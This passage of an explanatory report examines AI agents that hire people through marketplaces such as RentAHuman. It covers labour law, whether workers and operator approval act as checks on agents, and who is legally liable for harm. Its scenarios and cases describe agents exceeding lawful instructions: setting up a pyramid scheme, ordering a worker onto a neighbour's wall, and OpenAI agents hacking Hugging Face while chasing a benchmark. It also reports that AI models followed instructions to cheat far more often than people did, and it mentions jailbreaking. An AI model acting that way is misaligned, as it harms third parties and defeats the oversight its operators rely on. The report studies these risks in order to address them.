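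If the directive does apply, workers would have the right to learn how automated systems make decisions about them, challenge those decisions and ask a person to review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Only a human could decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms would also have to declare work in the country where it takes place, so an American company arranging errands in Barcelona would have to declare them in Spain.

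These rules were written for platforms such as Uber, whose own software manages the workers. On RentAHuman, the customer's software does much of the managing. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that platforms may not use automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on platform workers. Ten messages in a day might qualify, but Adi belonged to a customer, not to the platform. The directive also limits this protection to people with an employment relationship, so a self-employed courier would not benefit.

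On 12 June 2026, the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work. The treaty applies to platform workers whether they are employees or self-employed, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that it covers pay, safety, social security and management by algorithm, among other subjects.

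The treaty might therefore give some protection even to workers who could never prove they were employees. But it binds only countries that ratify it, and ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so it is unlikely to help anyone before the second half of 2027.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is intended for selecting job applicants, for monitoring and evaluating workers, or for allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. The category includes access to self-employment, so it can cover gig workers who aren't employees. An agent that chooses the nearest available person may fall outside the rule on allocating tasks, while one that ranks people by their past behaviour is more likely to be covered.

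The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and requires that the people affected be told about them. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Whenever they start, they may not cover a general-purpose agent that hires people, because the high-risk category depends on a system's intended use and the agent may not have been designed for hiring. The Act's duties for users also exclude personal, non-professional activities, so they would probably not apply to a man whose agent orders him a cold drink.

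### State law in the United States

California has had one of the strictest tests for self-employment since 2020. To treat a worker as self-employed, a business has to show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual line of business, and has an independent trade of the same kind. The property firm might pass the second part, since photography is not its business. RentAHuman would find it harder, because its business is arranging errands. However, California exempts referral agencies for certain services, including errands, if they meet certain conditions. RentAHuman's best defence would probably be that it only introduces workers to customers.

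Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and has required them to disclose its use. JURIST describes one example of such discrimination, an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that learned from old hiring data to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". An agent choosing between RentAHuman profiles could have similar biases, but the Illinois law covers employment, so it may not apply to one-off jobs done by self-employed people. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but the governor vetoed it.

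Laws on late payment to freelancers would be the most direct remedy when a requester takes the work and disappears without paying. New York, Illinois and California have such laws, which generally require written terms and payment within 30 days unless the contract sets another date. New York's law applies once a worker has done $800 of work for one client within 120 days, and Illinois's applies at $500. California's threshold is $250, but its law covers only certain professional services. At RentAHuman's median price, a worker in New York would need to do 32 jobs for the same requester before the law applied.

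## Does the hired human act as a check on the AI agent?

A hired worker is an unreliable check on an AI agent. Judging by experiments, many people will refuse an openly dishonest instruction. But workers on these marketplaces often don't know what they are helping with, and if one refuses, the requester can hire another.

### Three people who could say no

Up to three people could stop a harmful errand. The operator could refuse to let the agent post it, a platform employee could remove the listing, and the worker could decline the job. The operator and the platform employee fit the usual meaning of "human in the loop", while the worker may not know what larger task the errand is part of.

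Zhu and Cai warn that the phrase covers several jobs, and that the people doing them have different information. Someone who approves an agent's plan can't catch a mistake in a message it sends later, while a person reviewing every action may miss an important one among hundreds.

| Person | What they can see | What their refusal stops |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The goal, and the listing if the agent's software shows it | The task, before anyone hears of it |
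| Platform reviewer | The listing, and the account and payment records | The listing, for every worker on that site |
| Worker | The listing, the messages and the place itself | One hire |

The operator has the most information but is no safeguard when they intend the harm. The abuse found on RentAHuman in February 2026 looked like the work of such operators. Operator approval helps mainly when an agent has misunderstood its instructions, exceeded them or been hijacked.

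A platform reviewer is independent of the requester and can stop a task for everyone. But in RentAHuman's documented process, an administrator steps in only in a dispute, usually after the work is done. So the worker is often the only person outside the requester's control who considers the task before it happens.

### What a worker would need

A worker can be a dependable check on the agent only if they know what the task is for, can judge whether it is acceptable, can refuse it without losing money, and have somewhere to report it.

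RentAHuman gives workers little of the knowledge they would need to act as a check. Mehta and Deshkumar list "plausible deniability" among the site's attractions for an attacker, because workers see the task description but not the goal behind it. A requester who splits a job into harmless parts can hide the goal even from a worker who reads carefully. In February, the site's requester labels also didn't show workers that an agent might be involved.

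Judging whether a task is acceptable can take more skill than doing it. Most people would realise that attending a job interview under someone else's name is dishonest, but fewer would know whether they may legally photograph a particular depot, or what a stranger could do with a login code.

The February applications suggest that dubious wording did not deter enough people to leave bounties short of applicants. The typical bounty had 29 applications, while the one involving login codes had 79 and one related to impersonation had 72. These are only applications, and some people may have applied without reading carefully. The login-code bounty also offered $60, well above the site's median of $25. But if most workers screened out suspicious jobs, these bounties would probably have had fewer applicants than usual, unless the pay attracted many more people in the first place.

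Refusing a task costs a worker nothing before they apply, but it can cost them money later. Someone who takes a bus across town, finds something wrong at the door and refuses loses both the fare and the fee. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how agents should hand work to each other and to people, proposes contracts that protect both sides, with compensation for cancelled tasks and a right to renegotiate when circumstances change.

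A marketplace could extend this idea by covering the expenses of a worker who stops for a good reason. But someone would have to decide which reasons count, or people could collect money for errands they never meant to finish.

It is less clear how well workers can report a task. The public instructions for RentAHuman's MCP package describe disputes over poor work, but they are written for requesters and wouldn't necessarily mention a way for workers to complain. In the February data, requests for fake accounts stayed up for their full listing period, which suggests that nobody reported them or that reports had no effect. But the data excluded hidden and deleted bounties, so any listing that the platform removed after a complaint would be missing.

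### Do people refuse bad instructions?

The best evidence on refusal comes from an experiment about lying for money. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had one group of people write instructions and another group carry them out.

The 390 people in the first group each wrote instructions for somebody to report ten rolls of a die. They would earn from one cent for each reported 1 to six cents for each reported 6. Some asked for the truth, and others asked for a six every time, which the researchers called full cheating.

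Another 975 people then received four of these instructions each, saw the actual rolls and made the reports. They had a financial reason to obey, since one instruction was chosen at random and they earned five cents for every report that matched what its writer wanted, up to 50 cents. The researchers gave the same instructions to AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In a second version of the experiment, people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and paid a 35% tax to the Red Cross on whatever income they declared. They wrote instructions for someone else to declare the income, and 869 people acted on those instructions. Declaring nothing counted as full cheating.

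Across the two experiments, people followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the AI models followed about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Both groups nearly always followed instructions to be honest in the die-roll task, so the people were not simply careless or disobedient.

This is good evidence that many people will give up a little money to avoid lying for a stranger. It also suggests that a human worker adds some protection that a chain of only AI agents might lack. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

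The experiment is much less informative about errands. Its participants could see both the die and the instruction to misreport it, whereas a worker photographing a staff entrance sees nothing comparable to show whether the request is wrong. The participants also risked at most 50 cents, had not travelled for the task, and did not need the money for rent.

The researchers also assigned the instructions, whereas marketplace workers choose their own jobs. People with scruples can skip a suspicious bounty, so those who apply are probably more willing than average to carry it out. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had no social element, such as a chance to collude.

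Their instructions came from other people, so the experiment doesn't show whether workers would treat an AI's orders differently. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested this with a harmless rule in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*. They showed 977 Americans 20 coins on a screen, each worth ten cents. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule, which nobody enforced, was to wait until a sign changed. This took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost participants $1.20.

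Half the participants were told that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 64.3% of them followed it, compared with 63.9% of those told that another participant had chosen it. People were about as willing to obey a pointless and costly rule from an AI as from a person. This is some evidence that workers won't be more cautious simply because the requester is an AI.

The study doesn't show that participants would obey an AI's harmful orders, because following or breaking the rule affected nobody else. People may apply a different standard when an order would hurt someone. Whatever the participants had been told about the rule, they were also working for university researchers and might have trusted them to have a reason for it.

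### One refusal among 29 applicants

Even if most workers would refuse a task, the requester needs only one who accepts. Suppose a harmful bounty gets 29 applications, the February median, and the requester offers the job to one applicant after another. If each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all 29 refuse is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, so the requester finds someone about 95% of the time. If each has a 99% chance of refusing, the requester still finds someone about 25% of the time.

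Refusal at the rates in the cheating experiments would almost never prevent an agent from finding someone to do the task. If a quarter of applicants would comply, the chance that 29 in a row would refuse is about 1 in 4,000.

Real applicants don't decide independently, because they all read the same listing. Most will notice an obvious warning sign, but most will miss the problem if the listing looks innocent. At the extreme, if they all made the same decision, a 90% chance of refusal would stop the task 90% of the time instead of 5%. The real figure is somewhere in between, and nobody has measured it.

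Refusal is also a weaker check when more people apply. If five applicants each have a 90% chance of refusing, all five refuse only 59% of the time. Almost half of the listings in the May study had no applicants, so replacing a worker who refuses may have become harder since February, though a requester can offer more pay to attract applicants.

A dishonest requester who hires repeatedly could learn which workers ask no questions and hire them again. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose who would report their die rolls after seeing each candidate's past reports, and they preferred candidates who had lied.

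Refusing a task does much more to stop it if the worker also reports the listing and the platform acts. The table shows the chance that a bounty with 29 independent applicants still gets done if the platform removes the listing as soon as one person reports it.

| Refusers who report the task | If 90% would refuse | If 99% would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 25% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 9% |
| Half | 18% | 2% |
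| All | 10% | 1% |

The chance that the agent finds an applicant who complies before anyone reports the task is *q*(1 − *s*ⁿ)/(1 − *s*), where *q* is the share of applicants who would comply, *n* is the number of applicants, and *s* is the chance that a given applicant refuses without reporting. Even a low rate of reporting helps a lot, because one report protects against every remaining applicant who would comply.

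These figures rest on optimistic assumptions about the platform. Removal takes time, and an agent could accept several people at once or post the same job again under a new identity. Automatic removal would also let a prankster or a competitor take down honest listings. It would be safer to pause hiring after a report until an employee has reviewed it, which would delay an honest requester's job but not cancel it.

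### What a worker can see on the spot

The best argument for relying on workers is that they have information nobody else has. A text filter or a platform employee can screen the wording of a request to photograph an empty shop, but only the person standing outside can see that a family is living in it. Workers also decide whether to go ahead just before the physical act, when they can still stop.

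Workers have objected or refused before when they could tell something was wrong. Staff at Andon Labs' café objected to the eggs, a clerk at its shop would not leave the floor unattended, and the reporter Reece Rogers gave up his flower delivery. The café and shop staff knew their workplaces and had guaranteed pay, and Rogers didn't depend on the fee. An ordinary worker on a first errand at an unfamiliar address has fewer of these advantages.

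A worker who refuses on the spot also delays the requester more than one who refuses online. If nine in ten workers turn back at the door, the requester will need ten attempts on average, and each could take hours. A single refusal may prevent an errand tied to a particular time, such as meeting a man at 19:30.

Workers are better at catching mistakes than carefully planned harm. An agent that has confused two addresses won't have hidden the signs of its error, so the worker may notice them at once. But someone planning a burglary can ask for a photograph taken from a public pavement, which looks like an ordinary task to the worker.

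Some tasks will also seem too routine to question. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations to describe the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically about them. They apply it to AI agents and their human supervisors, but it also fits hired workers. Most people would probably take a $25 photograph without a second thought but question a request to follow a named person home.

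### Approval by the operator

An operator can stop a task before any worker sees it if the agent's software requires approval first. The simplest method is a permission prompt, which appears when the agent tries to use a tool and lets the operator allow or refuse it.

Zhu and Cai argue that if an agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, it has only notified the person, who has no control. On RentAHuman, a useful approval prompt would have to appear before the agent used the one-step hiring tool and show the full task description. If it showed only the tool's name and the price, the operator could approve a $25 errand without learning what it was.

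Zhu and Cai describe human involvement as a control channel "with its own failure modes". Prompts can be too frequent or too technical, and people get used to them or accept whatever the agent confidently recommends. Asking about everything also removes much of the benefit of using an agent. At the pace of the busiest MCP account in February, an operator would have had less than half a minute to read each bounty and think about what might go wrong.

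Researchers have built better interfaces for supervising AI agents, but have not shown that these interfaces work over long periods. Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Zhu and Cai discuss, lets a person plan a task with AI agents, approve risky actions and check the final answer. Its developers evaluated it with benchmarks, simulated users, qualitative studies and targeted safety tests. According to Zhu and Cai, these evaluations don't show whether people remain careful after weeks of approvals or when they supervise many tasks.

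*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes matching supervision to risk. Routine, reversible tasks would go ahead without interruption. For uncertain or serious ones, the system would add "cognitive friction", deliberately making approval take more effort, for example by requiring a written justification. An operator might not have to approve a call to a library about its opening hours, but would have to explain why an agent was trying to find a named person.

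Someone still has to decide which tasks are risky. If the agent decides, it may misjudge the danger of a task it has misunderstood. Fixed categories are harder to get around. A rule requiring approval for every request to locate or meet a person would have covered Clawdia's cold drink order. It would have interrupted a harmless order, but that is probably acceptable if such orders are rare.

Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to get explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. This is sensible for software, where many actions can be undone, but harder to apply to errands. Nobody can undo a visit to someone's door or recall a photograph once a stranger has it. Taken literally, the rule would require approval for nearly every physical job, and people would go back to approving requests without reading them.

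Spending limits don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The paper suggests capping transactions for agents that have not yet earned trust, which would prevent an agent from emptying its operator's account or hiring hundreds of people. The caps would do little to prevent a cheap but harmful errand, because any limit high enough for ordinary jobs would also allow it.

Approval also gives operators a reason to consider what they are asking for. In the first two studies by Köbis and colleagues, people could have a simple program report their die rolls. About 75% were honest when they had to specify the number to report for each roll, but about 15% chose full accuracy when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". People who reported the rolls themselves were honest 95% of the time.

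An operator who tells an agent to "get 500 followers by Friday" is in a similar position to the people with the dial, because the agent may buy fake engagement without the operator asking for it. Showing the operator the exact bounty might restore some of the reluctance that people had when they wrote out the rules, but nobody has tested this with hiring.

Approval becomes harder still when agents pass work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a user can't reasonably audit every step in a long chain of delegation. They propose, among other remedies, that an agent stop at certain points and ask the user to renew its authority. In hiring, the natural point would be just before a request goes to a person. Their framework is a design proposal, and they did not test whether these measures improve people's decisions.

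They also warn against putting people into a chain "merely to absorb liability". They call this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to take the damage in a crash. An operator who clicks "approve" forty times an hour could end up in that position. So could a worker, who is the easiest person to find at the scene and may know the least about the plan, although what a worker knew can affect who is legally responsible. Krook describes a related problem, in which responsibility becomes diffuse as a task passes from a user to an agent and then to a hired person. Each could assume that someone else had checked it.

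## Who is legally responsible when hired work does harm?

Someone who uses an AI agent to hire people for a crime is generally guilty of that crime, while workers who didn't know what they were helping with are not. The hard case is when an agent breaks the law while carrying out a lawful request. Then there may be nobody to convict, although somebody may still have to pay for the damage.

Most serious crimes require an act and a guilty mind, such as intent or knowledge. On a hiring marketplace, there may be no one person who has both. The worker may perform the act without knowing its purpose, the operator may never have wanted a crime, and the agent that planned the act isn't a legal person, so no court can try the agent. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) warns of a "liability gap" as agents become more autonomous. Krook uses an older term, "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias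 coined in 2004 for harm done by machines whose makers could not predict their behaviour.

### The innocent agent

English law has long held that someone who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime is guilty as if he had carried it out himself. Suppose a man gives a courier a parcel containing a bomb and says it is a birthday present, and the bomb kills the person who opens it. The sender is guilty of murder, but the courier is not. Lawyers call the courier an "innocent agent". LawTeacher's *Parties to Crime Lecture* gives two versions of the rule, one for people who lack the guilty mind and one for people who have a defence.

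Krook illustrates the rule with an English case from 1573. A man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their daughter, who ate it and died. According to the case summary *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, the court convicted Saunders of murdering his daughter but found his wife innocent because she did not know about the poison.

The case is an imperfect match, because Saunders wanted to kill his wife and never meant to use her to poison anybody. Hodder Education's *Transferred malice* treats it as an early example of a different rule, under which an intention to kill one person still counts if another dies instead. The case still supports Krook's main point about workers, that performing the fatal act is not enough to make someone guilty.

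A JURIST commentary imagines an operator who tells an agent to find out everything about someone's daily routine. One worker notes when the person leaves a building, another photographs a second address, and a third records which car is parked at a third address at night. The commentary considers the agent, the workers and the platform as possible defendants, but not the operator. If the operator wanted the information to stalk the person, the operator is the obvious defendant. The police may struggle to find the operator, but that is a problem of evidence rather than a gap in the law.

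### Krook's scenarios

Krook considers whether each party would be guilty in five scenarios, mainly under English law. The AI agent is not liable in any of them.

| Scenario | Operator | Developer of the agent | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds a lawful request | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The operator wants a crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
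| Nobody can identify the operator | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| A group of people instructs the agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Several agents work together | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

In the first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people on Fiverr to register a company and organise meetings. The user is shocked to find out, the developer did not foresee the scheme, and the workers may have thought they were doing routine office work. Krook concludes that there may be a crime with nobody responsible for it.

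The second scenario is simpler. A user wants to rob a bank, and the agent hires people to rent a van, drive it, and teach the user to shoot and pick locks. The user is guilty. The developer can argue that the user deliberately got around its built-in safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. The shooting instructor faces legal liability if the agent mentioned the robbery, but not if it passed the lessons off as a hobby.

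If the same user hides behind a shell company, the workers may be the only people the police can identify. Krook warns that investigators would then have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the workers responsible. The agent's messages to a worker could be the best evidence of what the operator asked for, particularly if the agent mentioned departing from its instructions.

In a system of several agents, the first agent gives work to the others, and each of them hires its own people. Krook compares this to terrorist cells, whose members know only their own part. A user who set up the system to commit a crime is still guilty, but one who started it for a lawful purpose may be too remote from the result to be held responsible. If the agents run on models from different companies, it is also hard to single out one developer as responsible.

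Krook assesses the liability of four parties in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one and not liable in nine, and in the other ten liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence. This count makes the gap in the law look larger than it is, though Krook takes it as proof of a clear gap. Five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the AI agent itself, and the law has no gap just because it doesn't punish a tool. Another concerns an operator who may well be guilty but hasn't been identified.

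It also makes more sense to ask whether anyone in a scenario can be convicted than to count the parties who can't. If a court convicts the bank robber, the crime has been punished even though the van driver was innocent. The gap is therefore the case where an agent, alone or with other agents, breaks the law for an operator with a lawful aim, using workers who suspect nothing.

### When ignorance stops protecting a worker

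Under a 1950 English judgment that Krook quotes, an accomplice must know the "essential matters" that make the act a crime. A worker who photographs a bank's staff entrance for $25, with no reason to suspect a robbery, would therefore not be liable as an accomplice. Krook adds that workers who take a "don't ask questions" approach may lose this protection, because English courts can treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge.

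The US Supreme Court set out a similar test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which it borrowed the idea from criminal law. The person must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A worker who writes "I'm fairly sure this is for a burglary, so don't tell me" would probably meet that test, but one who feels only vague unease about a strange errand would not.

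Krook also suggests that workers might be protected if they mistakenly believe the AI's activity is legal. A mistake about the facts can protect them, but in England and the United States a mistake about the law generally does not. Someone who attends a job interview under another person's name knows all the facts that make it dishonest, so they cannot escape liability by saying they didn't know it was a crime.

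In two places Krook relies on English rules that have since changed, and the changes matter to workers. He cites a 1985 case for the rule that someone who takes part in one crime can be guilty of a further crime they foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected this rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases* explains that an accomplice must now intend to assist or encourage the crime. Foresight can be evidence of that intention but no longer replaces it. Someone who knows about the crime and helps only for the money can still be guilty.

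The other change makes the law stricter. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, it is an offence in England and Wales to do something capable of assisting a crime, with the intention of assisting it, even if nobody goes on to commit the crime. The shooting instructor who knew about the robbery could therefore face charges even if the user decided not to rob the bank, although Krook writes that people who merely assisted would then be immune.

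### How much of the gap is left?

Some crimes don't require intent, which narrows the gap further. In England, a person can commit criminal damage through recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. If an operator knows that an agent has twice sent workers to break locks and leaves it running, the operator could be guilty when it happens a third time, even without having asked for a break-in. If a worker or a bystander dies, extreme carelessness can amount to manslaughter.

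JURIST regards generative agents as a new kind of problem because they can write an unlawful instruction that the operator "could not have predicted". But in negligence cases, courts in England and the United States generally consider whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not every step that led to it, so an operator who couldn't predict the exact words may still be liable. Someone who tells an agent with a credit card to make as much money as possible, by any means, can foresee that it might cheat. It would be much harder to foresee a crime by an agent told to photograph shops.

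The remaining cases are crimes such as fraud, which require dishonesty or intent, committed by an agent whose operator took reasonable care. Krook considers the lack of liability in these cases unjust to victims and argues that it leaves no deterrent. But a driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail is not a criminal either, and few people think the law should make them one. Victims in such cases mainly need compensation, which doesn't require anybody to have had a guilty mind.

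### Paying for the damage

Suppose a property firm tells its AI agent to get good pictures of an empty shop, the agent tells a worker to climb a neighbour's wall for a better angle, and the wall collapses. The firm never asked for anyone to climb the wall, but in California it could still have to pay. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the state's ordinary rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. The neighbour could argue that the firm was careless in letting software send instructions that nobody had checked.

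The firm could not defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred that defense for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. The rule came from AB 316, a bill that applies to civil defendants, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

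The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The property firm can still argue that it could not have foreseen the instruction or that the worker caused the damage, and the neighbour still has to prove carelessness. Krook expects the foreseeability argument to weaken as the risks of AI agents become common knowledge.

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, reached a similar result without a new statute. It rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own misleading statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger.

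An accident is more likely to happen without any bad instruction, such as when a worker driving to the shop hits a cyclist. The worker is liable if they drove carelessly, but in England and most US states a client usually isn't liable for the carelessness of a self-employed contractor. If the worker has no savings and their car insurance excludes paid errands, the cyclist may get nothing. The same would be true if a person, rather than an AI, had posted the job. Whether gig workers are employees therefore matters even to people who have never used the site, because employers generally have to pay for accidents their employees cause at work.

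JURIST also raises the question of who is bound by the contract when an agent hires someone. Most US states settled this long before RentAHuman by enacting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which allows software to make a contract for the person using it, even if nobody reviewed the deal. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) notes that 49 states have enacted it, and that companies can't use their terms to remove customers' right under the act to reverse some mistaken transactions. An unpaid worker in those states therefore probably has a contract with the agent's operator, but the contract is of little use if the worker can't find out who the operator is.

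### Suing the company that made the agent

Victims may prefer to sue the developer, which is easier to find and has more money. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. An injured person has to show that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A worker's part in the accident would not by itself reduce the developer's liability. But one dangerous instruction doesn't necessarily make an agent defective. The directive also covers injury and damaged property but not invasions of privacy, so it would not help the person whose routine the workers recorded.

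In the United States, courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI go ahead in a case about a teenager's suicide. Because the ruling came early in the case and the facts were so different, it gives limited support to a claim over a collapsed wall.

The biggest test of developer liability so far is a hacking case. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to do well on a benchmark. A few weeks after the break-in, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported that the law had no clear answer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

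California's claims concern OpenAI's own conduct, so the state doesn't need to show that the agents had a guilty mind. It alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance under state law because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit also relies on the state's law against unfair business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). California wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI says that every major AI lab has faced the same challenge and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

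These are allegations, and the case is only weeks old. It is easier than most marketplace cases would be, because OpenAI built the agents and ran them. On RentAHuman, one company may have made the model and another the agent software, while a customer gave the instructions. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October would make companies liable when their agents hack other people's systems. As Lopez describes the bill, it would not cover an agent that hired someone to climb a wall.

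Lopez is more concerned about self-sovereign agents, which no longer have an owner. If one caused harm, there would be nobody to sue, but Lopez accepts that no such agent has been documented.

### What the marketplace has to answer for

Online platforms commonly use their terms to pass responsibility to users. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* called the site a "venue" and made account holders responsible for anything done under their accounts. Newer terms mention AI directly. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, makes people solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions*. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes Chase bank terms that hold customers responsible even when an agent "exceeds the authority you gave it".

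If RentAHuman's terms work the same way, the company could use them against an operator who caused it a loss. But the neighbour with the broken wall never agreed to the terms, so they can't take away the neighbour's right to sue. A contract can't remove anybody's criminal liability either.

The platform's best protection in the United States is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Section 230 would probably block a claim that RentAHuman should have removed a harmful bounty. It doesn't apply to federal criminal charges or to text the company wrote itself, such as material for its own sign campaigns.

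US courts have also allowed some claims about what a site does rather than what it publishes. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California held that Section 230 did not block a woman's claim against the company behind a networking site for models. Two men had used the site to lure women to fake auditions and rape them, and the woman, one of their victims, argued that the company knew about the men and failed to warn her. The court did not decide whether the company had a duty to warn. In 2019 the same court let the city of Santa Monica penalise rental sites for processing bookings of unlicensed homes. RentAHuman also processes bookings and holds the money, so it would have a weaker defence if it knowingly kept paying workers for criminal jobs.

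In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects companies that host other people's content as long as they don't know it is illegal and remove it quickly once they do. They have no general duty to monitor that content, but a clear and specific report from a worker can end the platform's protection for that listing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2011 case about eBay that a marketplace can also lose protection by taking an active role, for example by promoting particular offers. Storing listings, setting terms and charging a fee are not enough to lose it. RentAHuman would probably be protected for an ordinary bounty, but perhaps not for a campaign it helped design.

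### Who should carry the risk?

Krook rejects punishing the AI agent because a user can open a new chat and commit the same crime again, and punishing the whole model would also affect copies that weren't involved. He discusses a proposal to group all of one person's agents into an "A-corp", a kind of company that could sign contracts and pay fines. This might help victims if the A-corp had money, but an operator expecting legal trouble could keep almost no money in it.

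Krook draws on the Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, for his approach to operators' liability. The Act has two rules, which he treats as one. The keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, has to pay for the harm it does even if the animal had always been gentle. The keeper of an ordinary dog is liable only if they knew that particular dog was dangerous. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a similar proposal from a group at Harvard to classify AI agents the way medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves.

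The tiger rule is a reasonable way to decide who pays when an agent with access to money and a hiring tool does damage, because the operator chose to use the agent, benefits from it, and can require approval for each job or buy insurance. It would be a poor test of criminal guilt, since careful people who asked for something lawful would be convicted. The Animals Act itself deals with compensation, not punishment. Neither civil nor criminal liability under the rule would do much to deter operators who expect to stay anonymous.

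Krook's proposed offence of knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards is fairer because it targets deliberate wrongdoers. But anyone who jailbreaks an agent to rob a bank is already committing a more serious crime, so the new offence would matter mostly when prosecutors can't prove what the person planned. Krook recognises that it would also need an exception for researchers who test safeguards.

Developers are best placed to prevent harm on a large scale, since one change to a model affects every agent that uses it. Krook would make them strictly liable for risks to society as a whole, as some chemical companies are for pollution. For smaller harms he favours an Australian approach that infers a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, so a firm that did almost no safety testing could count as reckless. This division is sensible because strict liability for every errand would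 make developers liable for lies that operators told their agents. Neither rule would have much effect on someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards.

Krook's proposal for workers is the weakest. In his introduction and conclusion, he calls for strict liability for workers where a risk is common knowledge, but in the part of the paper about workers he argues only for a duty to take reasonable care. In Krook's example, a worker would breach that duty by accepting a huge, unexplained bank transfer from an agent. Under strict liability, a worker could be guilty even after checking everything they could, like the courier with the parcel.

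Strict liability would also drive away cautious workers and leave requesters with the ones who don't care. It would make workers even more likely to become the "moral crumple zone" that takes the blame for other people's plans.

Worse, a worker who realised afterwards what an errand had been for could not report it without confessing to a crime. The police would lose a witness who might have the only messages that could identify the operator. Protecting workers who stopped and reported a job as soon as they understood it would do more to help the police catch the people behind it.
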